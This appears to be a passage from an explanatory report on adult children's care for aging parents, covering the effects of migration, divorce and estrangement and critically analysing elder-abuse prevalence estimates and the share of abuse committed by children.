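Over shorter periods the link seems to disappear. Hämäläinen and Arpino (2020), in *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal?*, followed adult children in Germany from 2009 to 2016 and found that those who had received help from their parents did not go on to give more help in return. The two results are compatible if adult children don't keep track of help from year to year but do remember, in a general way, how their parents treated them when they were young. That would also explain why children sometimes give little to a parent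 who abandoned them, even one who has since become rich.

### Do people help more when their children are watching?

There is less evidence for the demonstration effect. Supporting it would require showing that adults help their parents partly to set an example for their own children, and that the children follow it. The Minnesota twins offer a weak test of the first claim. Twins with more children did not spend more days with their parents. Each additional child was associated with slightly less time, under a day a year, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

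This counts a little against Cox and Stark. But the twins were between 38 and 58 when they answered, so many of their children must have been grown up, and the economists recorded how many children each twin had, but not whether any of them came along. The comparison also can't show whether children copy their parents, because both twins grew up watching the same mother and father.

A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. Grandparents like to see their grandchildren and often look after them, so a couple with a toddler has reasons to visit other than setting an example. A convincing test would separate help that children can see from help they can't. If people with young children drove their mothers to the doctor more often than other people did, but were no more likely to sort out their mothers' insurance after the children had gone to bed, that pattern would be hard to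 explain without the demonstration effect.

### Parents with nothing left to give

Most carers inherit little for the hours of care they give. In the Minnesota survey, 35 percent of twins whose parents had both died had inherited nothing. The average inheritance, counting those who got nothing, was $17,314 in 1993 prices, or about half a year's full-time earnings. Unpaid carers in the United States now give an average of 17 hours a week. Someone who did that for four years and then received the average inheritance would have earned about $5 an hour in 1993 prices. Even that is rarely a reward for the caring itself, because parents usually divide their estates equally and a sister who did nothing would have received the same amount.

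Children of poor parents often provide care too. In the Pew survey, caring was most common among people on lower incomes, whose parents also tend to be poor, so many of these carers can't be expecting much of an inheritance. Some may get something else in return, such as a place to live, and their lower wages also play a part, since they lose less pay by caring. Even so, if children cared mainly for the sake of an estate, one would expect the opposite pattern.

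Affection and the parent's need explain more of the care than money does, and reciprocity for a decent upbringing probably explains some of the rest. Exchange is still a motive in some families, especially where a child lives in the parent's house or the parent has openly promised a larger share of the inheritance. The demonstration effect is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

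Parents who lose their money do not usually lose their children's help, but they do become more dependent on it. A father without savings cannot hire an aide if his daughter is busy or has stopped speaking to him, so he has to rely on how much she cares and how much time she can spare. Savings also carry a risk, because a few children take a parent's money instead of waiting to inherit it. When a father needs more help, a daughter who cares about his welfare has a reason to do more, and so does one who feels she owes him for what he did when she was young. A daughter who is helping for an inheritance has a reason to do more only if he can offer more in return. Whatever her motive, she can do more only if she has the time.

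## When support is withdrawn: migration, divorce and estrangement

A daughter who works abroad cannot help her father out of the bath, however fond of him she is. A son whose parents divorced when he was six may hardly know the father who now needs his help. Other adult children know their parents well but have stopped speaking to them. A parent can lose a child's support in any of these ways without being abused.

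### Migration: money in place of help

Migrants often send part of their wages home as remittances, which can matter a great deal to a poor parent. In *Alone but Better Off*, Böhme, Persian and Stöhr studied people aged 60 and over in Moldova, then the poorest country in Europe. The average state pension in their sample was about $65 a month. Among those who lived without younger relatives, the median remittance was about as large as the median pension. Families spent remittances mainly on food and household bills.

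Money can replace a child's hands-on help only if there is someone to hire. Giles and Mu (2006) point out in *Elder Parent Health and the Migration Decision of Adult Children* that rural China had hardly any market for paid carers, so a son who earned well in the city could send his mother better food but could not easily hire someone to care for her.

Antman's *The Impact of Migration on Family Left Behind* estimates what a parent in Mexico loses when one child leaves for the United States. She used interviews from 2001 and 2003 in which people who had difficulty with activities of daily living reported how many hours each child had helped them in the past month and how much money each had given. Antman estimated how each child's contribution varied with what their siblings gave. She then simulated a typical family of seven children twice, once with all of them in Mexico and once with one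 of them in the United States.

When one of a parent's seven children emigrated, the help the parent received fell from 60 hours a month to 56. The total money they received fell by about 1 percent, too small a change to distinguish from none, so the parent got less help and no extra money. The departing child had given 3.7 hours a month, almost as much as the parent lost, so the other six did not noticeably do more. A parent of seven may manage without those four hours. Antman's model assumes that a child abroad gives no hands-on help, so on the same assumption a parent whose only child emigrates loses all of that child's help.

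### Which parents have children abroad

Comparing parents who have a child abroad with parents who don't can badly mislead researchers about how migration affects parents' health, because a parent's health affects whether the child leaves. Suppose a district has 100 healthy parents and 100 sick ones, and that migration has no effect on anyone's health. Fifty of the healthy parents have a child who goes abroad, but only 20 of the sick ones do, because the other sick parents' children stay to look after them. Of the 70 parents with a child abroad, 71 percent are healthy, compared with 38 percent of the 130 whose children stayed. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that emigration improves parents' health.

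Giles and Mu found that men in rural China were less likely to leave home for work when a parent was ill. They used surveys of families in four provinces, and treated a parent's death in the same year or the following two as a sign that the parent had been ill. A man with no siblings was 15 to 16 percentage points less likely to work away from home if a parent was ill. Each sibling reduced the effect by about 3 points, so about five siblings cancelled it. In a separate national survey, men were 26 points less likely to migrate if an older person in their household was in fair or poor health.

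The researchers found that a parent's illness had no significant effect on where women worked, which is surprising, since daughters provide more of the care in most countries. They suggest that a Chinese woman's duty passes to her husband's parents when she marries, so her own parents' illness matters less to where she works. The survey lacked the marriage dates needed to check whether daughters-in-law stayed at home instead. Siblings did not always agree on who should stay. In 11 of the 55 villages, local leaders named quarrels between siblings over the care of parents as the first or second most important source of conflict.

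In other places, selection makes emigration look worse for parents than it is. Moldovans with larger pensions were less likely to have a child abroad, since families often sent someone away because they were poor. Poor parents also tend to be less healthy to begin with, so simply comparing parents with and without children abroad understates any benefit from remittances.

### Health and loneliness

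To correct for selection, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that makes migration more likely but doesn't otherwise affect parents' health. Böhme and colleagues used economic growth in the countries where people from each village had already settled by 2004. A village whose earlier migrants lived in a country that then prospered would send more people, regardless of its pensioners' health. The researchers also used the presence of Soviet military personnel in a village before 1990, because contact with Russian speakers made it easier to find work in Russia later.

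With this correction, parents with a child abroad rated their health about one point higher on a five-point scale. They also found everyday tasks such as shopping and carrying water easier, ate a more varied diet, did less farm work and spent more time with friends. Böhme and colleagues found no effect on depression or anxiety.

Some of these estimates are too large to take literally. The average person in the sample had eaten about five of eight kinds of food the day before, and a child's migration was estimated to add almost four. If that were right, a typical person with a child abroad would have eaten only one or two if the child had stayed. After the strictest adjustment for testing many outcomes, only the effect on diet remained statistically significant. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, but they apply mostly to people who were still fairly fit, since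 only a tenth of the sample was 80 or over. A better diet may well be worth more to a 66-year-old than having a son nearby, but the comparison would be different for an 86-year-old who can't get out of bed alone.

Studies disagree even on whether children's migration helps or harms their parents. *Does it matter where the children are*, another study of Moldova that corrected for selection, found no significant effect on older people's physical health, housing, social life or emotional wellbeing. In Mexico, Antman found that having a child in the United States made parents more likely to be in poor health, and suggested that isolation might be the reason. She corrected for selection by using the mix of sons and daughters in a family and the share who were married. These instruments are questionable because married children and daughters may also affect a parent's health by visiting or helping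 more.

Two studies of rural China used the same national survey of older people, in different years, and reached opposite conclusions about how a child's migration affects parents' physical health. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to the Health of Elderly Parents When Adult Child Migration Splits Households?*, concluded that migration worsened parents' physical health and made them more depressed. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of adult children rural–urban migration on left-behind parents' health*, concluded that it improved physical health, mainly through income.

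The cleanest comparison comes from Tonga, where a lottery decided which applicants received visas to migrate to New Zealand. John Gibson and colleagues found that migration had no significant effect on the physical or mental health of older people in the applicants' households, even though income per person in migrants' households fell by about a quarter. But they counted everyone aged 46 or over as older, and not all of these people were the applicants' parents.

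Loneliness is the more consistent finding. *Migration of adult children and mental health of older parents 'left behind'* (Thapa, Visentin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 studies and found more depression and loneliness among parents whose children had moved away. Much of this research doesn't correct for existing differences between families whose children leave and families whose children stay, though this probably matters less here than it does for physical health. If healthier parents are more likely to let their children go, an uncorrected comparison should show less depression among them, but the review found more. Poverty biases the comparison in the opposite direction, however, because it drives children abroad and also makes parents unhappy.

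Overall, emigration has mixed effects on parents. It tends to help with things money can buy, but parents lose company and hands-on care, which matter more as they become frail. The Chinese results also suggest that many sons see migration as temporary and stay home or return when a parent is ill.

### After a parent's divorce

Divorce removes the husband or wife who would normally help a parent first, and it can weaken the parent's relationship with the children. I-Fen Lin (2008), in *Consequences of Parental Divorce for Adult Children's Support of Their Frail Parents*, separated these effects by comparing the children of divorced parents with the children of widowed parents, who have also lost a spouse. The children of divorced parents were as likely as the children of widowed parents to look after a frail mother, but less likely to look after a frail father.

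The most likely explanation is that fathers had less contact with their children after the divorce. In the generations Lin studied, young children usually stayed with their mother, and many fathers saw them only at weekends or gradually lost touch. These fathers had fewer chances to become close to their children and did less of the daily work of raising them. If reciprocity matters, doing less of that work also gave them a weaker claim on their children's help.

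Liliana Pezzin, Robert Pollak and Barbara Schone (2008), in *Parental Marital Disruption, Family Type, and Transfers to Disabled Elderly Parents*, also found that disabled parents could expect less support when their marriages had broken up, and that stepchildren were a poor substitute for biological children. This fits what Patterson and colleagues found about stepchildren. Surveys often put a stepparent who raised a child from the age of three in the same category as one who met her when she was forty, which probably hides some devoted stepchildren.

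Remarriage can make up for part of the loss, because a new wife may provide the care that a man's children don't. He is vulnerable if she dies or becomes ill first, because her children may feel they owe him nothing and his own may be used to leaving his care to her.

Divorce after fifty has become much more common in the United States since 1990. The children are usually adults by then, and many lived with their father throughout their childhood. Yet Lin, Brown and Mellencamp (2022), in *The Roles of Gray Divorce and Subsequent Repartnering for Parent–Adult Child Relationships*, found that fathers tended to lose contact with their grown children after a late divorce, while mothers tended to gain it. Many fathers seem to have relied on their wives to keep in touch with the children, for example by leaving most of each phone call to them, and may not know how to do it themselves.

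These results concern contact, and most people who divorce in their fifties do not need care for another twenty or thirty years. Researchers do not yet know whether the fathers who lost touch will also go without help, and some of these fathers may repair the relationship before they need it.

### Estrangement

Some children deliberately end the relationship, often after their parents divorce. AARP gives the example of Joshua Coleman, a psychologist who writes about estranged families. His daughter cut him off for a time in her twenties as she came to terms with her parents' divorce, but they are now close again.

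The best American figures come from Rin Reczek, Lawrence Stacey and Mieke Beth Thomeer (2023), who used a long-running national survey to follow 8,495 relationships with mothers and 8,119 with fathers between 1994 and 2018. According to ScienceBlog, they counted adult children as estranged if they had no contact with the parent, or had very little contact and were not close. Six percent of the children were estranged from their mother at some point, and 26 percent from their father. Daughters were 22 percent more likely than sons to be estranged from their fathers and slightly less likely to be estranged from their mothers.

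Most of these estrangements ended. *Adult children more likely to be estranged from dad than mom* (2022), a summary of the study, reports that contact resumed after 81 percent of estrangements from mothers and 69 percent of those from fathers. Together, the figures imply that about 1 percent of the children were still estranged from their mother and about 8 percent from their father. These estimates are rough because recent breaks had less time to heal before the study ended. The survey also could not show why people got back in touch or whether the reunions lasted.

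The study's main limitation as evidence about old age is that the parents were still fairly young. The mothers were born between 1957 and 1964, so even the oldest was only about 61 in 2018, and few can have needed help with washing or dressing. Some children who were out of touch at 25 may get back in touch when a parent has a stroke, and others may break off contact when a parent starts to ask for care. The figures therefore don't show how many 85-year-olds have an estranged child.

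A national survey in 2020 by the sociologist Karl Pillemer found that 27 percent of Americans were estranged from a relative. Journalists often quote this figure next to Reczek's, but it covers siblings, cousins and other relatives as well as parents. Neither figure supports the common claim that estrangement is rising sharply, and Reczek (2026) points out in *I talked to 68 adults who went no-contact with their families* that no study has tracked the rate over time. The consequences for parents may still be getting worse as families shrink, because a mother with one or two children has fewer others to turn to than a mother of five.

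In 68 interviews, Reczek spoke to people who had cut off a parent or another relative, usually after years of argument. Many had had difficult childhoods and some had suffered abuse, but they rarely gave this as the immediate reason for the break. They talked instead about how the relative had treated them in adulthood. One woman, 26, left after her father insisted that his daughters do things his way. Another, now 36, had asked her mother to admit to "horrible things" in the past and apologise, but her mother never did.

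Reczek explains these conflicts as a clash between two ideas of family. In one, parents and children are bound to each other for life, so a son takes in his sick father because he is his father. In the other, a family relationship depends on respect and support, as people now expect of a marriage. A father who holds the first view may see no need to apologise to a daughter who holds the second.

Parents and their adult children tend to explain estrangement differently. In *Giving Voice to the Silence of Family Estrangement*, Kristen Carr, Amanda Holman and colleagues (2015) asked estranged parents and adult children for their reasons. The parents most often blamed their children's sense of entitlement, or their relationships with people the parents objected to. The children most often blamed their parents' toxic behaviour, or said they had felt unaccepted and unsupported. The two groups came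 from different families, so the researchers could not compare two accounts of the same quarrel. Reczek, Stacey and Thomeer had reports only from the children, as PsyPost notes, and a parent might see a busy spell where a son reports a break.

A parent has little power to force a child to return. Reczek counts 27 American states with laws that make adult children responsible for aging parents, usually financially, but courts rarely enforce them. Chinese law lets parents who cannot work or are living in hardship sue their children for support. Such laws can at most get a parent money, not affection, and a parent might not be safe with a child who came only because a judge ordered it.

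### Caring for a parent who was abusive

Some people look after their aging parents even though those parents beat or neglected them as children, so the earlier relationship does not decide everything. In *Caring for My Abuser*, Jooyoung Kong and Sara Moorman (2015) studied adults in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed a group of people who finished high school in 1957. The carers were in their mid-sixties when surveyed, and their parents were very old. Some of the carers were looking after a parent who they reported had abused or neglected them in childhood.

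These carers had more frequent symptoms of depression than carers whose parents had not mistreated them. Providing the care could be a cause, since washing a man who used to hit you may bring back memories of the abuse. The mistreatment could also have a lasting effect of its own, because abused children are more likely to be depressed as adults whether or not they become carers. Kong and Moorman's comparisons suggest that it matters which parent they care for, since the link between mistreatment and depression was clearest among people caring for the parent who had harmed them.

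The research covers only people who became carers, so it cannot show how many adult children refuse to care for a parent who abused them. Those who agree may do so because they live nearest, their siblings have already refused, or they believe a child should look after a parent whatever happened. Some may still hope for an apology. An outsider who sees a daughter visit every evening can easily mistake these motives for affection.

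### Relationship and opportunity

The earlier relationship between parent and child has the clearest effect in divorced families. Lin found that divorced fathers were less likely than widowed fathers to get help from their children, though both groups had lost a wife. Migration depends much more on opportunity. Giles and Mu found that sons left when there was work and stayed when a parent was ill, and that the number of siblings at home strongly affected their decision. Some people look after an abusive parent, so a bad relationship doesn't always end care, particularly if nobody else is available.

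Having several children protects a parent better against migration than against estrangement. If one of four sons moves to Moscow, three are left. But a father who walked out when all four were small, or who bullied them all, may find that none of them will help him. He has some control over this risk at 35 but almost none by 85.

Such a father may have only one child still willing to help, and that child may be one he used to hit. Kong and Moorman measured how depressed these carers were, but not how they treated the parent.

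## How often adult children abuse or neglect their parents

Most sons and daughters never abuse their parents. In a given year, adult children probably physically abuse between one in 600 and one in 85 people over 60, and neglect between one in 85 and one in 27. The ranges are wide because, although researchers know roughly how many older people are abused, they disagree a great deal about how much of the abuse children commit.

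### How many older people suffer abuse

WHO's figure of about one in six comes from Yon, Mikton and colleagues (2017), in *Elder abuse prevalence in community settings*. They searched 14 databases for studies published up to June 2015 and kept 52 of the 38,544 records they found. These studies covered 28 countries and measured past-year prevalence, the share of people abused at least once in the last twelve months, among people aged 60 and over who lived outside institutions. In a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the studies' results, they estimated an overall prevalence of 15.7 percent, with a plausible range of 12.8 to 19.3 percent, allowing for chance.

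A newer global estimate is much higher. *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* (Focardi, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Kitaw and colleagues that puts past-year prevalence at 27.6 percent. The best-known American figures are lower than both estimates. For the *National Elder Mistreatment Study* (2009), Acierno, Hernandez-Tejada and colleagues telephoned random households and interviewed 5,777 people aged 60 and over. Eleven percent reported some mistreatment in the past year, not counting financial abuse.

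| Past-year prevalence | Yon and colleagues (plausible range) | Kitaw and colleagues | Acierno and colleagues, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological or emotional abuse | 11.6% (8.1–16.3) | 20.9% | 4.6% |
| Financial abuse | 6.8% (5.0–9.2) | 11.7% | 5.2% (by family only) |
| Neglect | 4.2% (2.1–8.1) | 19.3% | 5.1% ("potential neglect") |
| Physical abuse | 2.6% (1.6–4.4) | 7.9% | 1.6% |
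| Sexual abuse | 0.9% (0.6–1.4) | 1.5% | 0.6% |

In the first column the types add up to more than 15.7 percent, partly because some people suffer more than one kind of abuse.

The estimates differ most on neglect, which is nearly five times as common in the 2025 review as in the 2017 one. Neglect almost certainly did not increase that much in a few years, so the two reviews must have used different kinds of study or defined neglect differently. The calculations below use the 2017 and American figures, which are closer to each other.

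Individual studies differ even more than the reviews do. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2026), Filipska-Blejder, Biercewicz and colleagues reviewed 28 studies from 2010 to 2022 and found rates between 2.2 and 81.2 percent. Yon's team found that results varied with sample size, the country's wealth and how researchers collected their data, but found no significant link with gender. A companion meta-analysis, *The Prevalence of Self-Reported Elder Abuse Among Older Women in Community Settings* (2017), put physical abuse of women at 1.9 percent and neglect at 4.1 percent. Both figures are slightly below those for men and women together, so mothers do not seem to be at much greater risk than fathers in these surveys.

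Much of the variation comes from how interviewers ask about abuse. Acierno's team compared their results with another national American survey, by Laumann, Leitsch and Waite, which asked a single question about violence: "Is there anyone who hits, kicks, slaps, or throws things at you?" In that survey 0.2 percent said yes, while 1.6 percent reported physical abuse in Acierno's. Acierno's interviewers had first explained that they wanted to hear about incidents involving people the respondent knew, including incidents nobody had reported to the police. Without that explanation, people tend to think of violence by strangers. But Laumann's survey found more emotional abuse. In it, 9 percent said that someone insulted them or put them down, about double the share who met Acierno's stricter definition.

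### How much of it children commit

Acierno's interviewers asked people who had suffered abuse about the most recent incident. A spouse or partner was responsible in 57 percent of physical abuse cases, an acquaintance in 19 percent, a child or grandchild in 10 percent, another relative in 9 percent, and a stranger in 3 percent. Children and grandchildren were responsible in 19 percent of emotional abuse cases, compared with 25 percent each for spouses and acquaintances.

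*Elders and Their Care Today*, a training course that draws on the same survey, attributes 28 percent of neglect to spouses. Children's share must be less than 72 percent, because other relatives, friends and paid carers also neglect older people.

Spouses also outnumbered children as abusers in one of the earliest random surveys, which Karl Pillemer and David Finkelhor carried out in Boston in the 1980s. They attributed this to the fact that abuse usually happens between people who share a home, and many more old people live with a spouse than with a child. The risk was similar for people who lived only with a spouse and those who lived only with a child. Later national surveys had mixed results, with partners the largest group of abusers in Britain and adult children the largest in Ireland.

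In Australia, the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* found that most perpetrators were relatives, especially sons and daughters. But Scimex's *How prevalent is elder abuse in Australia?*, a summary on a science news site, puts the share of all relatives, including partners, at only half. Either way, the children's share must be well below half. Among older people in the sample from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, adult children made up 13 percent of perpetrators and sons- and daughters-in-law another 11 percent, according to Compass, an Australian website about elder abuse.

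### Why hospital and police cases point to children

Researchers who start from known cases usually find that children commit much more of the abuse. Focardi and colleagues reviewed emergency department records from 2017 to 2022 at Careggi University Hospital in Florence and found 67 patients aged 65 or over with suspected or confirmed abuse. Of the 64 cases with an identified perpetrator, adult children were responsible for 29 (45.3 percent), spouses or partners for 23 (35.9 percent), other relatives for eight, and people outside the family for four. *Caregiver Abuse of Chicago Chinese Older Adults in a Community-Dwelling Population* (Dong and Li, 2015) cites a Hong Kong study in which children committed the abuse in 75 percent of cases. Canadian police records also name grown children more often than spouses.

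Definitions explain a little of the difference. The Florence team left out assaults by strangers, and would probably also have left out most of the acquaintances reported as abusers in Acierno's American survey. If only relatives count, children's share of physical abuse in the American survey rises from 10 percent to 13 percent (10 out of 76). In Florence it was 48 percent (29 out of 60).

The Florence patients were also older, averaging 75.5 years against 71.5 in the American survey, and 58 percent lived with relatives. An older group includes more widows, so fewer of its members could be hit by a husband. The American interviewers questioned people by telephone, which left out parents with advanced dementia, many of whom depend on a child.

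The way cases come to light probably explains more. Staff at Careggi opened a case only if something made them suspicious, rather than asking every older patient about abuse. They opened cases for 0.8 percent of the records the researchers screened. Hospitals that questioned patients directly or used a screening tool mostly found rates of 2 to 7 percent. More than half of the victims at Careggi had come in because of an injury, so the records provide little information about insults, missed meals or money missing from bank accounts.

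The American survey found 10 incidents by children for every 66 by spouses and other relatives, while the Florence hospital recorded 29 cases by children and 31 by other relatives. For this selection alone to explain the gap, the hospital would have to be roughly six times as likely to record an assault by a child as one by any other relative. That is possible, since a woman whose husband has hit her for forty years may be practised at hiding it. But six times is a lot, and some of the gap is probably a real difference between the two populations. Italian sons and daughters, for example, tend to live with their parents for longer. The sample also has only 64 cases, so the true share of abuse by children among patients like these could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-fifths.

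Population surveys are a better guide than hospital records to what happens to older people in general. Hospital records cover the cases that doctors and social workers see, in which the abuser is often the patient's son or daughter.

### The chance that a child harms a parent

Multiplying the prevalence of a type of abuse by the share that adult children commit gives the chance that one of an older person's children abuses them in that way in a year. Dividing that by the number of children gives an approximate rate per child. The table assumes that each parent has three children.

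| | Physical abuse, low | Physical abuse, high | Neglect, low | Neglect, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-year prevalence | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Share committed by children | 10% | 45.3% | 28% | 72% |
| Older people harmed by a child in a year | 0.16% (1 in 625) | 1.2% (1 in 85) | 1.2% (1 in 85) | 3.7% (1 in 27) |
| Rate per child, with three children | 0.05% (1 in 1,900) | 0.4% (1 in 250) | 0.4% (1 in 250) | 1.2% (1 in 80) |

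The low estimate for physical abuse uses American figures for both steps. The high estimate combines the 2017 global prevalence with the Florence share, which is almost certainly too large for the general population, so the true rate is probably in the lower half of the range. Australian figures support this. The Australian Institute of Family Studies found that 2 percent of people aged 65 and over had suffered physical abuse in the past year. If children committed 13 percent of it, they physically abused about one in 400 older people (0.26 percent).

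The low estimate for neglect assumes that children are responsible as often as spouses are. That seems a safe minimum, because in Wolff's count more children than spouses look after older Americans. The high estimate cannot be right, because it attributes all neglect by people other than spouses to children. If children's share of neglect matched their share of carers, about 40 percent, they would neglect roughly 2 percent of older people a year.

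The American measure of neglect is also broader than it looks. *Prevalence and Correlates of Emotional, Physical, Sexual, and Financial Abuse* (Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) defines potential neglect as a need for help that nobody was actively addressing. A widower who needs a ride to the doctor, and whose only daughter lives abroad, could count as neglected under that definition, even if nobody has taken on his care. But if the 2025 global figure of 19.3 percent is right, children neglect between 5 and 14 percent of older people a year, several times the estimates in the table.

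Several other assumptions affect the results, mostly by modest amounts. The American survey grouped grandchildren with children, which makes the children's share slightly too high. Some older people have no children, and if that is true of one in ten, the rates among parents are about a ninth higher than the table shows. The calculation treats the most recent incident, which may have happened years ago, as typical of the past year. It also counts each victim once, although two children may mistreat the same parent. Dividing by three spreads the risk evenly among siblings, though it is probably concentrated in one of them. A larger error comes from parents who cannot or will not tell an interviewer what happened, so the real rates are probably higher.

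The estimates also cover everyone over 60, most of whom do not depend on anybody. In the American survey, the 37.8 percent who said they needed some help with daily activities were about twice as likely as the others to report emotional abuse, but Acierno and colleagues found no such link for physical abuse. The strongest predictors of physical abuse were little social support and being under 70. The table may therefore be about right for violence against dependent parents who can still describe what happens to them. The table leaves out emotional abuse, but by the same method, children and grandchildren emotionally abused about 0.9 percent of all the older people in the survey (19 percent of 4.6 percent). The rate was presumably higher among those who needed help.

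A yearly rate is a poor guide to the risk over a whole old age, because the same parents may suffer abuse year after year. At a rate of 0.16 percent a year, adult children would hurt 2.4 percent of older people over fifteen years if the victims were different every year, but only 0.16 percent if they were always the same people. Abuse was chronic or ongoing in just over half of the Florence cases, so the true total must fall between these figures.

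### Killings of parents

A few adult children kill a parent. Homicide records depend less than surveys on victims' willingness to report abuse, because killings usually come to official notice. In Britain and the United States, parents make up a small minority of homicide victims, and most of the children who kill them are sons. The Femicide Census, a British project that documents women killed by men, regularly lists mothers killed by their sons, although husbands, boyfriends and former partners kill far more women.

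These deaths are too rare compared with assaults to affect the estimates above. They are also an unreliable guide to how common less severe violence is, because many of the parents were middle-aged and did not depend on the child who killed them.

### Spouses compared with children

By the American figures, an older person's spouse is much more likely to be violent than any one of their children. In Acierno's survey, 1.6 percent of people had been physically abused, 57 percent of them by a spouse or partner, which comes to about 0.9 percent of the sample. Only 57 percent of the sample had a spouse or partner, so the rate among those people was about 1.6 percent. The low estimate for a single child is 0.05 percent, about a thirtieth of that.

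Most of this difference probably reflects who lives with whom. A husband is there every evening, while a son may visit once a fortnight. Pillemer and Finkelhor made a fairer comparison in Boston, between people living with a spouse and people living with a child, and the gap largely disappeared. The low average rate for children is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a widow who moves in with her son, because it includes sons who live in other towns. Moving in does not make a gentle son violent, though. Some grown children live with a parent because their own lives have gone badly, and they may differ from other children in ways that matter more than living together.

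### What children and care-home staff admit

Researchers have also surveyed people who might commit abuse. Dong and Li interviewed 548 Chinese American adults in and around Chicago who had a parent aged 60 or over. They concluded that 59.8 percent had reported elder abuse, but that figure is misleading because they counted anyone who said yes to even one item on a ten-item screening questionnaire. The items included having access to a parent's bank account and sometimes having trouble getting a parent to control their temper. The item closest to violence was sometimes feeling forced to be rough with a parent, which 4.8 percent reported, but it described a feeling rather than an act and had no time limit. The sample was also not random, since the researchers recruited people through community centres and advertisements.

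According to *Unmasking Elder Abuse*, a Spanish study by the Queen Sofía Center found that 1.5 percent of dependent older people said they had suffered abuse, while 4.6 percent of people caring for a dependent older person said they had mistreated that person during the year. The figure rose to 5.7 percent among those caring for someone highly dependent. Because it is unusual for people to admit to more wrongdoing than their victims report, the gap suggests that dependent people leave much of their abuse unreported.

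Far more care-home staff admit to abuse. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) combined four studies in which researchers asked a total of 1,405 staff whether they had abused residents, and 64.2 percent said they had in the past year. Psychological abuse was the most common kind, at 32.5 percent, followed by neglect at 12.0 percent. WHO gives 9.3 percent for physical abuse.

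This 64.2 percent is the share of staff who have mistreated at least one resident, and each worker looks after many, so it is not comparable with the 15.7 percent for older people in the community or with any of the rates for children. If a care assistant looks after 20 residents in a year and has a 5 percent chance of mistreating each of them, the chance that she mistreats none is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. About 64 percent of such assistants would therefore mistreat at least one resident. Among daughters with the same 5 percent chance of mistreating the one parent they look after, only 5 percent would do so. These numbers are invented, and real mistreatment is not spread so evenly, but the example shows that the staff figure could be higher even if staff treated each person no worse than relatives do.

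Reports from residents are a better comparison, though there are far fewer of them. In the same review, 14.1 percent of residents, or relatives answering for them, reported physical abuse by staff in the past year, more than five times the 2.6 percent for older people in the community. But this estimate comes from four studies with 718 people in total, and the plausible range runs from 1.9 to 58.3 percent. The residents were also frailer than most people who live at home. Neither of the reviews by Yon and colleagues compares residents with equally frail parents whose children look after them at home, so it remains uncertain whether a parent who needs help with washing and dressing is safer with a daughter or in a care home.

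## What surveys and official reports of elder abuse miss

Estimates of how many parents are harmed by their children depend on what older people tell interviewers, and some victims keep quiet. A larger group will tell an interviewer but never become known to the police or social services. Writers on elder abuse often confuse these two groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 older people in a town are abused in a year, 76 of them would tell an interviewer, and agencies learn of three of those 76. The agencies miss 97 victims, and a survey would miss 24. Dividing 76 by three measures how far the agencies' count falls short of the survey's, but it doesn't account for the 24 who kept quiet.

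### The source of the 1-in-24 figure

The claim that only one in 24 cases of elder abuse comes to light comes from *Under the Radar* (2011), a study of New York State by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, a non-profit agency for older people. In the summer of 2009, interviewers telephoned randomly selected households and surveyed 4,156 people aged 60 and over, though someone else answered for 156 of them. They asked about abuse by people in a position of trust, and 76 in every 1,000 reported abuse within the past year.

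The team also asked 419 agencies, including the police, social services and domestic violence programmes, how many older victims they had served in 2008. From the 325 replies, the team counted 11,432 victims, or 3.24 per 1,000 older residents, after adjusting for people who had gone to more than one agency. The survey rate was 23.5 times as high.

| Type of abuse | Survey, per 1,000 | Agencies, per 1,000 | Ratio |
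|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Physical and sexual | 22.4 | 1.13 | 19.8 |
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12.0 |
| Any | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |

Neglect seems to be the least likely to reach an agency, perhaps because it leaves no single event to report. The ratio for emotional abuse is misleadingly low because the New York team counted insults only if they were frequent and very serious. If the team had found the 4.6 percent rate that Acierno and colleagues found nationally, the ratio would have been about 34.

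The overall ratio is also less exact than it looks. Some agencies had no usable records, which makes the agency count too low. The agencies' clients included people with dementia and some victims of strangers, both of whom the survey left out. The survey team also counted some serious events as recent when people could not say whether they had happened in the past year. Of the 94 people who had suffered physical abuse at any time since turning 60, 93 were counted in the past-year figure. A follow-up with the survey's participants a decade later found that 2.3 percent had suffered physical abuse between 2009 and 2019 (Pillemer and Burnes, 2021, *Elder Mistreatment is Pervasive in New York State*). That is implausibly close to the 2.2 percent originally counted for a single year. The follow-up probably missed some victims, since the frailest people had died or dropped out, but the 2009 figure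 was probably too high as well.

### How the figure came to be misused

Surveys can count abuse that victims never reported to the authorities, because interviewers ask people directly. WHO overlooked this in its *Elder Abuse Fact Sheet* (2018), where it called its survey-based estimate that 15.7 percent of older people suffer abuse each year a likely underestimate, "as only 1 in 24 cases of elder abuse is reported". The 1 in 24 ratio, from New York, was calculated using a survey as the measure of the true rate, so it cannot show that surveys are too low. Multiplying 15.7 percent by 24 would also give an impossible rate of 377 percent.

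The argument is missing from WHO's 2024 fact sheet but still appears elsewhere. The National Center on Elder Abuse, an information service funded by the US government, puts the ratio next to a warning that prevalence figures are probably too low. Wyman, Dion Larivière and colleagues (2026), in *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, use the ratio as evidence that the global survey figure is an underestimate. Surveys may well miss a lot of abuse, but the evidence for that has to come from the surveys themselves.

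### Who never gets asked

To take part in the New York survey, people had to live outside a care home, speak English or Spanish, and be able to use a telephone. They also had to give their marital status, date of birth and age, with the age correct to within a year. Some people with early dementia must have passed this light test. Even so, very few participants needed help with daily tasks. The researchers gave this as the main reason they found so little neglect, since a person who needs no help cannot go without it.

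Leaving out people with dementia is a serious omission for them, but it changes the overall rate only modestly. If a survey missed the roughly 6 percent of older people who have dementia, and they were abused at five times the rate of everyone else, the true rate would be about a quarter higher than the survey's. Excluding care homes affects estimates of abuse by children even less, because most of the abuse researchers have measured there is by staff.

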